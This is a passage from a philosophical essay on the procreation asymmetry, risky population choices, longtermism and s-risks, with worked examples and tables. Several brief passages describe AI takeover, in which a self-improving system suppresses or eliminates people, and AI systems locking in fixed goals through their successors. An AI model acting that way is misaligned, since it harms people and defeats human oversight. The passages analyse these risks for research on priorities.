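N is the total welfare of the necessary people, who exist under both options. Contingent people exist under only one. M is the total welfare of a matched number of contingent people, equal to the number in the smaller option, B. X is the total welfare of the excess contingent people in A, and min(0, X) means that X counts only if it is negative. No particular people are the excess ones, so we divide A's contingent welfare between the matched and excess groups in proportion to their size, which treats each contingent person in A as having the average welfare.

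For example, suppose that under B, Adam has a welfare of 10 and two other people have 4 each. Under A, Adam has 9 and five different people have 6 each. Adam's loss contributes −1. Two of the five newcomers are matched with the two other people in B, so M rises from 8 to 12 and contributes 4. The other three have a total of 18, which contributes nothing because it is positive. The sum is 3, so we ought to choose A.

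If the five newcomers lived at 4 instead, the matched term would be zero, and we ought to choose B to spare Adam the loss of one unit. The view is hard because the three extra happy people wouldn't justify that loss. On the corresponding soft view, their welfare could cancel Adam's loss but not push the sum above zero, so either option would be permissible.

The theorem makes it easy to extend the formula to risky choices by replacing the number of people in each group with the expected number, and total welfare with expected total welfare. A person counts as necessary in a given state of the world if they would exist in that state whichever option we chose. The average welfare of contingent people becomes their expected total welfare divided by their expected number.

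### A thousand extra people

Suppose that we can create 1,000 extra people at no cost to anyone else. With probability p they will all live at −50, and otherwise they will all live at 5. Nobody exists under only the other option, so the matched number is zero and all 1,000 people are excess. Their expected total is

1,000 × (5 × (1 − p) − 50 × p) = 5,000 − 55,000p

This is negative exactly when p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. The next table compares three ways of treating the choice. The strict reading uses Thomas's principles to extend the verdicts about risk-free cases to risky ones, so only the expected misery counts.

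| p | Expected total | Total view | Wide, hard view | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,945 | create them | either is permissible | −50, so don't create them |
| 5% | 2,250 | create them | either is permissible | −2,500, so don't create them |
| 1/11 | 0 | either is permissible | either is permissible | about −4,545, so don't create them |
| 20% | −6,000 | don't create them | don't create them | −10,000, so don't create them |

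The wide, hard view and the total view imply that creating these people is wrong in the same cases. But when the risk of a miserable life is below 1/11, the total view requires us to create them, while the asymmetry permits us not to.

The 1/11 threshold depends on weighing a unit of misery and a unit of happiness equally. If misery counted twice as much, the threshold would be 1/21, and if it counted ten times as much, 1/101. Risk aversion would also lower the threshold. On a lexical threshold view, if a life at −50 were so bad that no happiness could outweigh it, any p above zero might be too high.

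The principles imply the same verdict if each of the 1,000 people has a separate 5% chance of living at −50, because each person's prospects are the same as in the 5% row of the table. We would then expect about fifty miserable people and 950 happy ones. Holtug's last generation are in roughly this position, since some of their descendants will almost certainly be miserable. On Thomas's approach, they may have children if the expected total welfare of their descendants is positive and nobody else is made worse off.

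### Is it reasonable to take a risk for nothing?

The shared gamble is harder to justify than the separate ones because, if all 1,000 people turn out to be miserable, no happy person exists to offset their misery. We would be forbidden to create these people if we knew they would be miserable, but not required to create them if we knew they would be happy. It is therefore unclear why we may take the risk.

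The offsetting reading gives a partial answer. If adding happy people is incomparable with adding nobody, then creating nobody is better if the lives would be miserable, but neither better, worse nor equally good if they would be happy. So we can't argue that creating nobody is at least as good whatever happens. Someone could still argue that we shouldn't risk doing something forbidden when the alternative is certain to be permitted. The theory has to reject that argument, because it would also make Eve's coin toss wrong.

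Thomas acknowledges a similar puzzle in a choice between two gambles, one that creates Eve at welfare level 1 if a coin lands heads and one that creates her at level 10 if it lands tails. Choosing the first seems gratuitous. But if we knew how the coin would land, the asymmetry would permit either choice, and it is hard to see why not knowing should change that. On the wide view we ought to choose the better gamble, and on the narrow view either is permissible. He suggests that the second gamble might be better as a means to valuable outcomes without being required.

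### Fairness and the three principles

Some people who care about equality will reject the principles themselves. Suppose that Adam and Eve each have an even chance of living at welfare level 9 or 5. Personwise supervenience implies that it doesn't matter whether they always end up equal or always end up unequal, because each person's chances are the same. Statewise supervenience treats giving a benefit to Eve the same as tossing a coin to decide whether she or Adam gets it, but many of us would prefer to toss the coin. Scale invariance conflicts with theories on which the value of extra people shrinks as the population grows.

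Thomas sets these concerns aside because he wants a theory of impartial beneficence, to which we could add reasons of fairness. He also argues that rejecting statewise supervenience is harder than it looks. Suppose we will create Eve at 10 and Eve′ at 1. If we call the elder Ann and the younger Bea, but don't know whether Eve is the elder, then from our point of view Ann and Bea each face a gamble between 10 and 1. The same future looks risk-free under one pair of names and risky under the other. Anyone who thinks it matters who gets what in each state has to explain which names we should use.

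### When an extra option makes things worse

The beatpath method has unwelcome results of its own. A commenter on *New GPI paper* gives the following example.

| | First person | 1,000 other people |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 100 | Ω |
| Option 2 | 400 | 0 each |
| Option 3 | −100 | 1 each |

In a choice between options 1 and 3, a hard view requires option 1, with a reason of strength 200. When option 2 is also available, we have a reason of strength 300 to move from 1 to 2, and one of strength 500 to move from 2 to 3, since the thousand people gain 1,000 units and the first person loses 500. The chain from 1 to 3 is as strong as its weaker step, 300, which beats the 200 for moving directly back. So the view requires us to make the first person miserable for the sake of people whose lives are barely worth living, only because we could have chosen option 2. Another commenter replies that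 this would happen only if something like option 2 were really available. That makes the problem rarer but doesn't explain why an option we reject should have this effect.

Campbell's proof that theories based on avoiding harm have at least one of four unwelcome results suggests that defenders of the asymmetry will have trouble escaping cases like this. In his key example, Ella can live alone at −9, she and many other people can live at 1, or she can live at −10 while the others live at 1,000. The four results are:

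- We may create only miserable lives when we could have created only happy ones.
- Adding an option can require us to give Ella an even worse life than the bad one we must avoid.
- We may choose an option that harms unlimited numbers of extra people by unlimited amounts.
- In some choices, everything we could do is wrong.

The beatpath method gives the second of these results. Ella would gain 10 units by moving from −9 to 1, and the others would gain far more by moving to 1,000, so the chain to the last option is much stronger than the one-unit reason to go back. Yet if the middle option weren't available, we wouldn't be required to lower Ella from −9 to −10. Campbell thinks the problem extends to the asymmetry itself. If we have no duty to create happy people, it is hard to see how we could have a duty to make someone else worse off to create them.

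The beatpath method also applies only when all the options are available at once. In the earlier circle, someone choosing one step at a time could move from option 1 to option 2, then to option 3, and then back to a version of option 1 in which Adam lives at 99 instead of 100. Each move would follow the stronger reason, but the result would be worse for Adam and better for nobody. If all four options were available together, the method would rule out the last one. Thomas doesn't offer a theory of choices made in sequence, though a generation deciding about the far future can't make all its choices at once.

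### Can a tiny chance of a terrible future decide everything?

Since the theory uses expected totals, a very unlikely outcome can determine the verdict if it contains enough people. Suppose that the future will almost certainly contain ten billion people at 50, for a total of 5 × 10¹¹, but has a one in a million chance of instead containing 10¹⁷ people at −50. The expected misery is 5 × 10¹², ten times the expected happiness, so on this theory we ought to prevent this future even though it will almost certainly be good. The break-even probability is about one in ten million, and nobody can estimate the chance of a terrible future that precisely.

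Tiny chances of wonderful futures count too, because they can offset the expected misery and so make it permissible to create the future, but they can't make it a duty. A small change in the estimated chance of either wonderful or miserable futures can change whether creating the future is permissible.

The soft view can also permit enormous losses for a tiny chance of a wonderful future. Thomas imagines replacing a one in a billion chance of extinction with a one in a billion chance of 10²⁰ flourishing lives. The expected gain is 10¹¹ lives, more than ten times the number of people alive, so the total view would require us to sacrifice the welfare of everyone now alive to get it. The soft view wouldn't require this but would permit it, because it always permits whatever maximises expected total welfare. Rights may forbid the sacrifice, but they would have to come from outside the theory.

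The hard view forbids that sacrifice, since the extra happy lives can't justify any cost to people who exist anyway. But it would still require an equally large sacrifice if doing so removed a one in a billion chance of 10²⁰ utterly miserable lives. So tiny probabilities matter on both views, though on the hard view they matter mostly because of misery. This is partly why Thomas thinks many asymmetric views would favour reducing the number of bad future lives and how bad they are.

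Reliance on tiny probabilities is also a problem for longtermism without the asymmetry. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, argues that on some plausible views about how the world works, the expected advantage of longtermist projects depends heavily on such probabilities. The case for them may then rest on a tolerance for what he calls "Pascalian fanaticism".

Thomas's principles make it difficult to respond by ignoring probabilities below some level. By the same steps as in the die example, creating one person who has a one in a million chance of living at −50 and would otherwise live at 5 is equivalent to creating a million people, one of whom is certain to live at −50. So if we ignore the tiny chance, we also have to ignore the one miserable person among the million. That person's misery is certain, and the asymmetry began with the thought that such misery counts.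 Anyone who wants to ignore tiny risks without ignoring small minorities has to give up at least one of the three principles.

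## Does longtermism survive if happy future lives add nothing?

The asymmetry removes most of the value of preventing extinction, the best-known longtermist project. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, accept that this part of their case depends on controversial views in population ethics, but argue that we can also influence how lives go in a future that will be populated whatever we do. Improving those lives, they say, is good on nearly any plausible theory.

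### A future with people in it either way

The reply's general method is to look for conditions that the world might settle into, that would each last a very long time, and that differ in value. If we can make a better one more likely, our influence doesn't fade with time. Extinction and survival are one such pair. Greaves and MacAskill's other example is a choice between civilisations run by artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain.

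They describe two ways this could go badly. In a takeover, an AI system improves itself until it can suppress or eliminate people to further its goals. In an entrenchment scenario, an authoritarian country develops superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world, and its ruler eventually hands power to an AI with the same ideology. Either regime could last as long as civilisation does, because software can copy itself and doesn't age.

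Either regime could have a large population. More resources help with most goals, so the ruling system would have a reason to settle other stars and a use for an enormous workforce. The workers might all be AIs, but Greaves and MacAskill think such beings could well have moral status, and a human ruler might want human followers too. If so, work on AI would change how good or bad future lives are but leave their number roughly the same.

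The reply also holds if the future will be bad on balance. Suppose that 10¹⁴ people will live, with an average welfare of −12. The total view and every version of the asymmetry imply that preventing their existence would be an improvement. But if we can't or won't do that, raising their average welfare to −10 is still a gain of 200 trillion units.

### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence about the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Experts at the time tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence between 1% and 10%. Greaves and MacAskill assume a chance of only 0.1% over the coming century, and they assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. On these assumptions, the $1 billion reduces the risk by 0.001 percentage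 points, or one in 100,000. If smaller sums work in proportion, $100 reduces it by one in a trillion.

They multiply this by three estimates of the expected number of future lives: the earlier 10²⁴ and Earth-only 10¹⁴, plus a middle figure of 10¹⁸. They again compare the results with malaria bednets, which save 0.025 lives per $100. The last two columns below show the same calculation under the asymmetry. The 1% in the third column is purely illustrative.

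| Expected future lives | Value of $100 on the total view, in lives saved | Miserable lives averted per $100, if the catastrophe would make an extra 1% of lives miserable | Extra miserable share at which AI work matches bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 10 billion | 1 in 40 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 10,000 | 1 in 40 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 | 1 | 1 in 4,000 (0.025%) |

The total view's figures are so high because the paper treats the catastrophe as at least as bad as extinction, which would lose the value of every future life. Under the asymmetry, only the extra misery counts. With 10¹⁴ future lives, an extra 1% living in misery is a trillion people, so a one in a trillion reduction in risk prevents one miserable life in expectation. That is still forty times the number of lives that bednets save. This result matters because it holds on the smallest estimate, where pandemic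 preparedness and further asteroid detection both fall short of bednets.

This assumes that preventing a miserable life is as good as saving a child's. If each miserable life had a welfare of −5 units and each rescued child gained 50, the break-even share would be ten times higher, at 0.25%.

The larger uncertainty is whether the catastrophe would produce more misery than there would be if we avoided it. If the civilisation that avoided it would contain more miserable people, spending to prevent it does harm. Greaves and MacAskill consider how wrong their numbers would have to be for bednets to do more good. With 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and $1 billion removing only 0.001% of that chance, $100 would save just 0.001 lives, and they call this combination of assumptions unreasonable. But a critic who accepts the asymmetry can grant all their original assumptions and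 still reasonably doubt that the miserable share would rise by 0.025%.

The same work can also be defended without counting future people. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, a one in a trillion reduction saves 0.008 lives per $100, about a third of what bednets achieve. If we replace the assumed 0.1% risk with 5%, the median answer in two surveys that the paper cites, the figure becomes 0.4, sixteen times what bednets achieve. Bednets mostly save children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, so the gap would be smaller if we counted years of life. Someone who accepts the asymmetry could therefore fund AI safety for the sake of people alive today without being a longtermist. These figures are from 2021, when only one major foundation focused on these risks, according to the paper. Greaves and MacAskill say that their argument depends on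 such neglect.

### When the number of people changes too

The population won't be exactly the same size either way. A ruling AI might support few conscious beings, or it might support none, leaving the future as empty as if we had gone extinct. Suppose the choice is between the following two futures, in which happy people have a welfare level of 50 and miserable people −50.

| | Larger future | Smaller future |
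|---|---|---|
| People | 100 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Miserable share | 0.1% | 1% |
| Miserable people | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| Average welfare | 49.9 | 49 |

The larger future is better on the total view but worse on the strict reading, because it contains ten times as many miserable people, even though each person in it is a tenth as likely to be miserable. The reply can therefore fail on the strict reading even when the catastrophe would make people worse off on average.

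A wide person-affecting view matches the trillion people in the smaller future with a trillion from the larger one, who are better off by 0.9 units each on average, so it prefers the larger future. Greaves and MacAskill have such views in mind when they say that person-affecting theories will tend to agree with total utilitarianism about AI catastrophes.

On the narrow view that Greaves and MacAskill discuss, however, two outcomes are incomparable whenever they contain different people, as any two long futures will. They reject such views as implausible for this reason. It is hard to believe that a future of flourishing people is no better than an equally large future of barely happy people, just because the people are different. A narrow view that includes the asymmetry could still count the miserable lives in each future against that future. But if happy lives can justify creating miserable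 ones alongside them, the view will permit either future as long as happiness outweighs misery in both.

In a footnote, they also set aside critical-range views, on which adding lives within some range of welfare makes an outcome neither better nor worse. This omission matters here because the offsetting reading, which avoided Holtug's argument about extinction, is a critical-range view whose range starts at zero and has no upper limit. It agrees with the reply when the two populations are the same size, but a difference of one person can change the ranking.

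To see why, compare three futures. Future A has 100 trillion people at welfare 1. Future B has 100 trillion and one people at welfare 50. Future C has the same people as A, still at welfare 1, plus one person at welfare 10 quadrillion. C only adds a happy life to A, so it isn't better than A. C has as many people as B and a higher total, so it is better than B if we rank populations of equal size by their totals. B therefore can't be better than A, even though it looks far better.

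Nobody could have a welfare of 10 quadrillion, and a defender could cap the range at, say, 100. One extra person could then cancel at most 100 units of gain, but adding anyone above the cap would improve the world, which gives up part of the asymmetry. The wide view instead avoids the problem by allowing the circular rankings that Thomas's method was designed to handle.

Lesser disasters could also change the size of the future. In their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, which they summarise in Tremlett (2025), *Summary thread*, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden use three fertility models to examine whether the global population would recover after a catastrophe. Only the Malthusian model clearly predicts recovery when people die but buildings and machines survive. None predicts it when the disaster destroys people, physical capital and natural resources in equal proportion. A disaster that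 killed a tenth of humanity could therefore leave every later generation smaller than it would have been, so futures of equal size may be rarer than the reply requires.

### Neutrality doesn't protect the present

Some critics of longtermism hope that neutrality about creating happy lives will bring morality closer to common sense. Kieran Setiya, reviewing a book by MacAskill, argued that if neutrality is right, small risks of extinction no longer overwhelm our other concerns. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, replies that neutrality has longtermist implications of its own because it is "greedy", meaning that added lives can offset losses to people alive now.

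Suppose the welfare of eight billion people falls from 50 to 10, a loss of 320 billion units, and 100 trillion people with welfare 1 are then born. The new people add 100 trillion units, far more than the living lose. If gains and losses simply add up, greatly lowering the welfare of everyone alive to create a vast population with lives barely worth living would not make things worse.

Steele finds the reverse implication more disturbing. Setiya compared world peace, the death of 99% of humanity, and extinction, and suggested that most people see a bigger gap between the first two than between the last two. Neutrality removes the huge gap between the last two, as he wanted, but it also makes peace incomparable with extinction, even though peace would enormously benefit people now alive and trillions of people would go on to have excellent lives.

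She concludes that those who resist longtermism should dispute its empirical assumptions, such as whether we can shape the far future without giving up too much. This seems right about neutrality as a theory of value, but the total view can imply that we ought to sacrifice present welfare for enough future happiness, while neutrality implies only that the result wouldn't be worse. Under neutrality, a longtermist who wants to demand anything of the living still needs a reason other than adding happy people.

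Even if happy future lives add nothing, preventing miserable ones is still a reason to care about the far future. Thomas concludes that many asymmetric views would require people now alive to make large sacrifices so that there are fewer bad future lives and those lives are less bad. The asymmetry therefore changes the purpose of the sacrifices but doesn't remove the demandingness that drives many people away from longtermism.

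### Making good futures better

MacAskill's more recent work also starts from the assumption that humanity survives. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), his essay series for the research group Forethought, distinguishes Surviving, the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we do. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, and the future would then be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the remaining risk would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable in value, because improving a future that is already good may be much less tractable.

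This argument doesn't rely on preventing extinction, but it may still fit the asymmetry poorly, because most of the 72% could be happiness. Suppose the future will contain 100 trillion people at welfare 10. We could multiply total welfare by ten either by raising everyone to 100 or by having ten times as many people at 10. On the total view, these improvements are equally good. On the wide view, the first is good and the second is neutral, and on the strict reading, neither counts.

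MacAskill also counts misaligned AI takeover as a failure to survive, which puts it among futures worth roughly zero, whereas the argument in the 2021 paper depends on takeover leaving a large population whose lives could go well or badly. On the total view, a lifeless machine economy and a world in which great joy and great torment cancel out are both worth zero, but on the strict reading the second is far worse. Anyone who accepts the strict reading therefore needs to know how much suffering there is in a future that is worth zero on the total view.

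He doesn't oppose work on s-risks, and says it might be the top priority on some values. Allowing for moral uncertainty, he estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. Even so, he suspects that creating more good is generally the higher priority, because he expects missed opportunities for good to be more common than the creation of bads, and because s-risks are hard to reduce. If missed happiness counts for nothing, as on the strict reading, only the second reason remains.

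Members of the Effective Altruism Forum held an *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025. They debated and voted on whether, at the margin, it is better to work on reducing the chance of our extinction than on increasing the value of futures in which we survive. The organisers' wrap-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote only as a picture, with no count or average. The written comments better explain why people disagreed.

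In Tremlett (2025), *Discussion Thread*, many supporters of work to prevent extinction said that improving the future might matter more but looked much harder. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, gave a person-affecting argument for prioritizing improving the future. He sees no value in ensuring, for their own sake, that future beings exist, so he thinks preventing extinction mainly benefits the billions who would otherwise die. If we survive, the welfare of an astronomical number of beings could be at stake, and he would give them priority because there are so many.

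The organisers defined "our" extinction as that of intelligent life originating on Earth, which could include digital minds. An AI takeover that killed every human might then not count as extinction, and one voter ignored the definition for that reason. Extinction in this sense is also much less likely. In Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, the researcher Fin Moorhouse put its chance this century at much less than 1%. MacAskill preferred to ask whether we will pass the point of no return this century, and guessed 1% to 5%.

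In the same symposium, Mogensen raised a problem that is more serious for the asymmetry than for the total view. Extinction is permanent, but changes to values and institutions may fade unless some event locks them in. MacAskill thinks such a lock-in is quite a bit more likely than extinction this century. Mogensen's gut reaction, on a question he hadn't thought about much, was that extinction is at least as likely. If he is right and little gets locked in, believers in the total view can go back to preventing extinction. People who think happy future lives add nothing can't, so their longtermism depends much more on our ability to make lasting changes to how future lives go.

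## How could the future come to contain vast suffering?

A longtermist who gives no weight to adding happy lives will look first at the futures that would contain the most misery. Althaus and Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) calls the risks of such futures s-risks and defines them as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". An amount is significant if it is large compared with the future suffering that we should expect and could influence.

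S-risks overlap with existential risks, which threaten to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. Painless extinction would be an existential catastrophe without vast suffering. A permanent tyranny that tortured most of its subjects would be an existential catastrophe that also caused vast suffering. An s-risk need not be an existential risk, however. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. This is an s-risk, but the future keeps nearly all its potential because it has ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one.

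Suppose each happy being has a welfare of 50 and each unhappy one a welfare of −50. On the total view, the event removes 5 × 10²⁶ units from a total of 5 × 10³⁶, or one part in ten billion. On the strict reading, it lowers the value of the future from zero to −5 × 10²⁶. On the offsetting reading, the future with the unhappy beings is still no worse than extinction, but it is worse than the same future without them, because the event adds only unhappy beings. All three theories count the event as bad, but they disagree about how much we should give up to prevent it.

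In a 2017 talk, published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*, Max Daniel defined s-risks by a fixed standard. The suffering must be severe and vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. Suppose we should expect, and could influence, a million times as much future suffering as history has contained. An event that added a hundred times as much as history has would then be an s-risk by Daniel's definition but hardly significant by Althaus and Gloor's standard. Neither definition sets a minimum probability, so an s-risk may be extremely unlikely.

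Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. It can be a by-product of pursuing something else, someone can inflict it on purpose, or it can arise in nature without any powerful agent. He warns that his examples may cover only a small fraction of the possibilities, noting that medieval scholars could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb.

### Suffering as a by-product

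Baumann calls the first type incidental. An agent with large resources, such as a company, a state or an AI system, wants something, and the most efficient way to get it involves beings that can suffer. The agent is indifferent, or would prefer a painless method but won't spend the extra resources on one. If the victims can't defend themselves and nobody else steps in, the agent can repeat the method wherever it has resources.

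Industrial farming follows this pattern. People want cheap meat, and the cheapest way to produce it keeps animals in miserable conditions. According to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, farmers have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and about 70 billion in 2020. Baumann doesn't count this as an s-risk, because the suffering would have to be several orders of magnitude greater. But a much larger civilisation could reach that scale if it kept farming animals this way.

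Digital workers could be in a similar position. DiGiovanni compares them with enslaved people, whose owners mostly didn't aim to make them suffer but allowed it because they gave them no moral consideration. If it's easy to build capable minds that don't suffer, this s-risk is unlikely by default. Baumann gives one reason to think it may be hard. Animals evolved to learn from pain, so learning may be more efficient with both negative and positive signals.

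Detailed simulations are a less familiar possible source of vast suffering. A civilisation that expected to meet others might simulate how different kinds of life evolve in order to predict how those others would behave. If the simulations were accurate enough, the creatures inside them might be sentient, and generation after generation would endure hunger, disease and predation. Helping them would make the simulation less accurate. Baumann also mentions entertainment, since people who enjoyed gladiator fights might have enjoyed simulated ones whose victims could really suffer.

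Vast suffering could occur without anyone knowing about it. Daniel points out that the first sentient AI systems might be unable to communicate in language, so people could create huge numbers of them and cause them to suffer without realizing it.

People could also cause vast suffering by taking wild animals to other planets. The settlers might only want a living landscape, but they would have caused whatever the animals suffered there.

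### Suffering inflicted on purpose

Baumann's second type, agential s-risks, includes cruelty, revenge and threats. Few people want others to suffer for its own sake, so cruelty would produce an s-risk only if cruel people had a great deal of power. Psychologists have found that sadism correlates with psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, so people who enjoy hurting others may also be unusually manipulative and keen to gain power. Past dictators eventually died or lost power, but one with advanced technology might be able to make a regime permanent.

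The desire for retribution is much more common. Many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is necessary to deter or reform them. DiGiovanni notes that this attitude appears throughout history, which suggests it won't disappear by itself. A ruler who shared it could punish digital prisoners for as long as the computers kept running.

Threats could lead to suffering even if no one is cruel or believes in retribution. Suppose two powers compete for resources and only one cares about suffering. The other can threaten to create suffering minds unless it gets what it wants. If the compassionate side refuses, the other must either carry out the threat or lose credibility the next time it makes one. Both might have preferred a deal, as both sides in a war often would.

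Daniel illustrates the motive with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, in which an uploaded human mind called Greta refuses to run her owner's house. The operator speeds up time for her, so she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He inflicts this pain only to make her obey.

Threats don't always lead to harm, though. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) notes that threats may rarely have to be carried out to work, and that potential victims could prevent them by committing in advance not to give in.

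### Suffering in nature

Wild animals make up the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth, and if similar animals live and suffer on many other planets, there may already be suffering on an astronomical scale. DiGiovanni cites an estimate that the Milky Way may have billions of planets that could sustain life, but nobody knows whether any of them has sentient life.

Baumann considers natural s-risks less worrying than the other two types. We have found no sign of life elsewhere, and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on this scale. Some natural suffering might also be too far away for anyone to reach.

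Future people might not relieve natural suffering even if they could reach it. They might be indifferent, have other priorities, prefer to leave nature undisturbed, or fear making things worse. DiGiovanni expects the last reason to weaken as forecasting improves. Unlike the other types, natural suffering would continue if humanity died out, so it gives us no reason to regret our survival.

### Could AI systems suffer?

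Many of these scenarios require digital minds that can suffer. The evidence on whether such minds are possible is mostly expert opinion, because there is no agreed test for machine consciousness.

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They asked participants to consider only digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median participant gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, and a 20% chance that someone will have created one by 2030, rising to 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

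Caviola and Saad recruited through research groups and networks interested in the subject, so they probably overrepresented people who think digital minds are likely or important. They also cite a larger survey of AI researchers and the American public, in which both groups' median estimate was that AI systems with subjective experience are as likely as not to exist by 2050. This suggests that the date doesn't just reflect their choice of sample, though all of these groups could be wrong.

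A mind can have experiences without suffering, so Caviola and Saad asked whether the combined welfare of all digital minds would be positive or negative ten years after the first one appeared, assuming that the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The 52 respondents gave an average answer of 4.4 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), and 20% expected a negative balance.

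The optimists suggested that developers might design digital minds to be happy, perhaps because happy ones would be more productive or easier to sell, and that the minds might be able to change their own unpleasant states. The pessimists expected developers to care about usefulness and obedience instead, and worried that training with rewards and punishments could be intensely unpleasant. The median participant thought only 37% of digital minds would be created by people who intended to create one. That favours the pessimists, since nobody would design for the welfare of a mind they didn't know they were making.

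The asymmetry also makes the net balance less important. The median participant expected digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one. If 5% of that capacity belonged to miserable minds, it would be equivalent to fifty million miserable people, and on the strict reading, the other 95% would do nothing to offset this even if they were thriving. An expert who answered 6 out of 7 might therefore be predicting a future that someone with this view would consider terrible.

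### How likely are s-risks?

Industrial farming shows that people can cause enormous suffering without wanting it, when the victims are unfamiliar and have no power. Digital minds could be even easier to ignore than animals. Caviola and Saad's participants broadly expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds could suffer or flourish, and expected only moderate support for protecting them from harm within the first decade.

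Competition could increase suffering, because a company that pays to avoid it may lose business to one that doesn't. Advanced technology could also make bad values permanent. An AI system with fixed goals has a reason to ensure that its successors share them. Distant settlements might also be unable to coordinate on reforms.

In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) identifies the ability to create vast numbers of beings as a basic risk factor. If the number of beings were fixed, their lives could still be horrible, but total misery would be much more limited. He suggests some philosophical ideas may also be risk factors, such as the idea that adding more and more happy lives is important even if it increases extreme suffering.

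There are also good reasons to doubt that the future will contain vast suffering. Most agents have goals other than causing suffering, and people generally prefer to avoid it. Rising wealth has brought better health and, by many measures, greater satisfaction with life, and moral concern has gradually extended to more beings. Anthis replies that most of this progress has benefited humans, and that even Americans report being about as happy as they were in 1972.

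A better reason for optimism is that technology may make suffering unnecessary. Cultivated meat could replace farmed animals, and if work doesn't require the capacity to suffer, developers could leave it out of digital workers. This would help even if those in charge were indifferent, provided the painless option was cheaper. But it wouldn't prevent cruelty, revenge or threats, which depend on victims who can suffer.

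Some writers argue that the overall probability of an s-risk is significant because there are so many routes to one. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* claims that even if each route is highly improbable, the chance that at least one occurs is much higher. This is true if the routes are independent. With twenty independent routes that each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is about 18%. But suppose that all twenty require some development that has only a 2% chance of happening, and that each would then have a 50% chance. Each route still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is only about 2%. Many of the routes above share requirements, particularly digital minds and very powerful AI, so treating them as independent probably overstates the risk.

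Althaus and Gloor also argue that suffering is easier to produce than a good future, which requires many things to go right at once. This is convincing if a good future needs freedom, friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure. But if simple pleasure is enough, it is not obvious why it should be harder to produce than simple pain, and they admit that an indifferent AI system might create happy minds by accident too. Someone who accepts the strict reading, though, should expect an indifferent process to make things worse even if it creates equal amounts of joy and pain.

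Published estimates of how likely s-risks are don't help much. Daniel claimed in 2017 that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than human extinction from AI, but gave no number. He reasoned that s-risks require only artificial sentience and superintelligent AI, both of which he considered plausible. But extinction doesn't require AI systems to be sentient, let alone to suffer in vast numbers, so his comparison holds only if those further steps are fairly likely. DiGiovanni, writing later for the same organisation, says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction.

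Anthis comes closest to a numerical estimate. He scored the arguments for and against expecting human expansion into space to be good, then combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. These percentages describe how often his methods gave each result, not the probability of an s-risk, and he says to take them with "golf balls of salt".

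Althaus and Gloor, who have reason to emphasise the danger, think expected future happiness is probably greater than expected future suffering if we weigh extremes of each equally. They reject the million-to-one ratio that some effective altruists gave them privately, because it leaves too little room for error. They also think the median future is less likely to be good than the average suggests, since a few unlikely futures with vast happiness raise the average.

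Our instincts about probability may not help much either. Daniel thinks we underestimate s-risks because we can't recall any past examples. Baumann worries that a vivid scenario can seem more representative than it is. Both could be right, in which case people would worry too little about s-risks as a whole and too much about the particular ones they have read about.

### Are a few terrible futures responsible for most expected suffering?

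If a few unlikely futures account for most expected suffering, it may be better to focus on preventing those than on improving the most likely futures.

DiGiovanni gives two reasons to expect this. First, if we avoid s-risks, future people may have both the technology and the will to eliminate familiar sources of suffering without our help. Second, even if those sources persist, the observable universe currently contains very little suffering compared with how much it could contain. Moving from a typical future to one with no suffering might therefore reduce suffering far less than moving from a terrible future to a typical one.

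Baumann treats the question more formally in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021). He suggests that the amount of suffering may be the product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful groups cooperate and what they value. Such products tend to follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few outcomes can be many times larger than the rest. The parameter σ measures the spread, and the following table shows how much depends on it.

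| σ | Suffering in a future worse than 99% of others, compared with the median future | Share of expected suffering in the worst 1% of futures | Share in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 times | 9% | 39% |
| 2 | about 100 times | 37% | 76% |
| 3 | about 1,000 times | 75% | 96% |

Suppose we can either cut suffering by a tenth in every future or halve it in the worst 1% of futures. The first option reduces expected suffering by 10%. If suffering is lognormally distributed across futures, and σ is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm, the second reduces expected suffering by about 5% if σ is 1, 19% if σ is 2 and 37% if σ is 3. The better option therefore depends on σ, which nobody knows.

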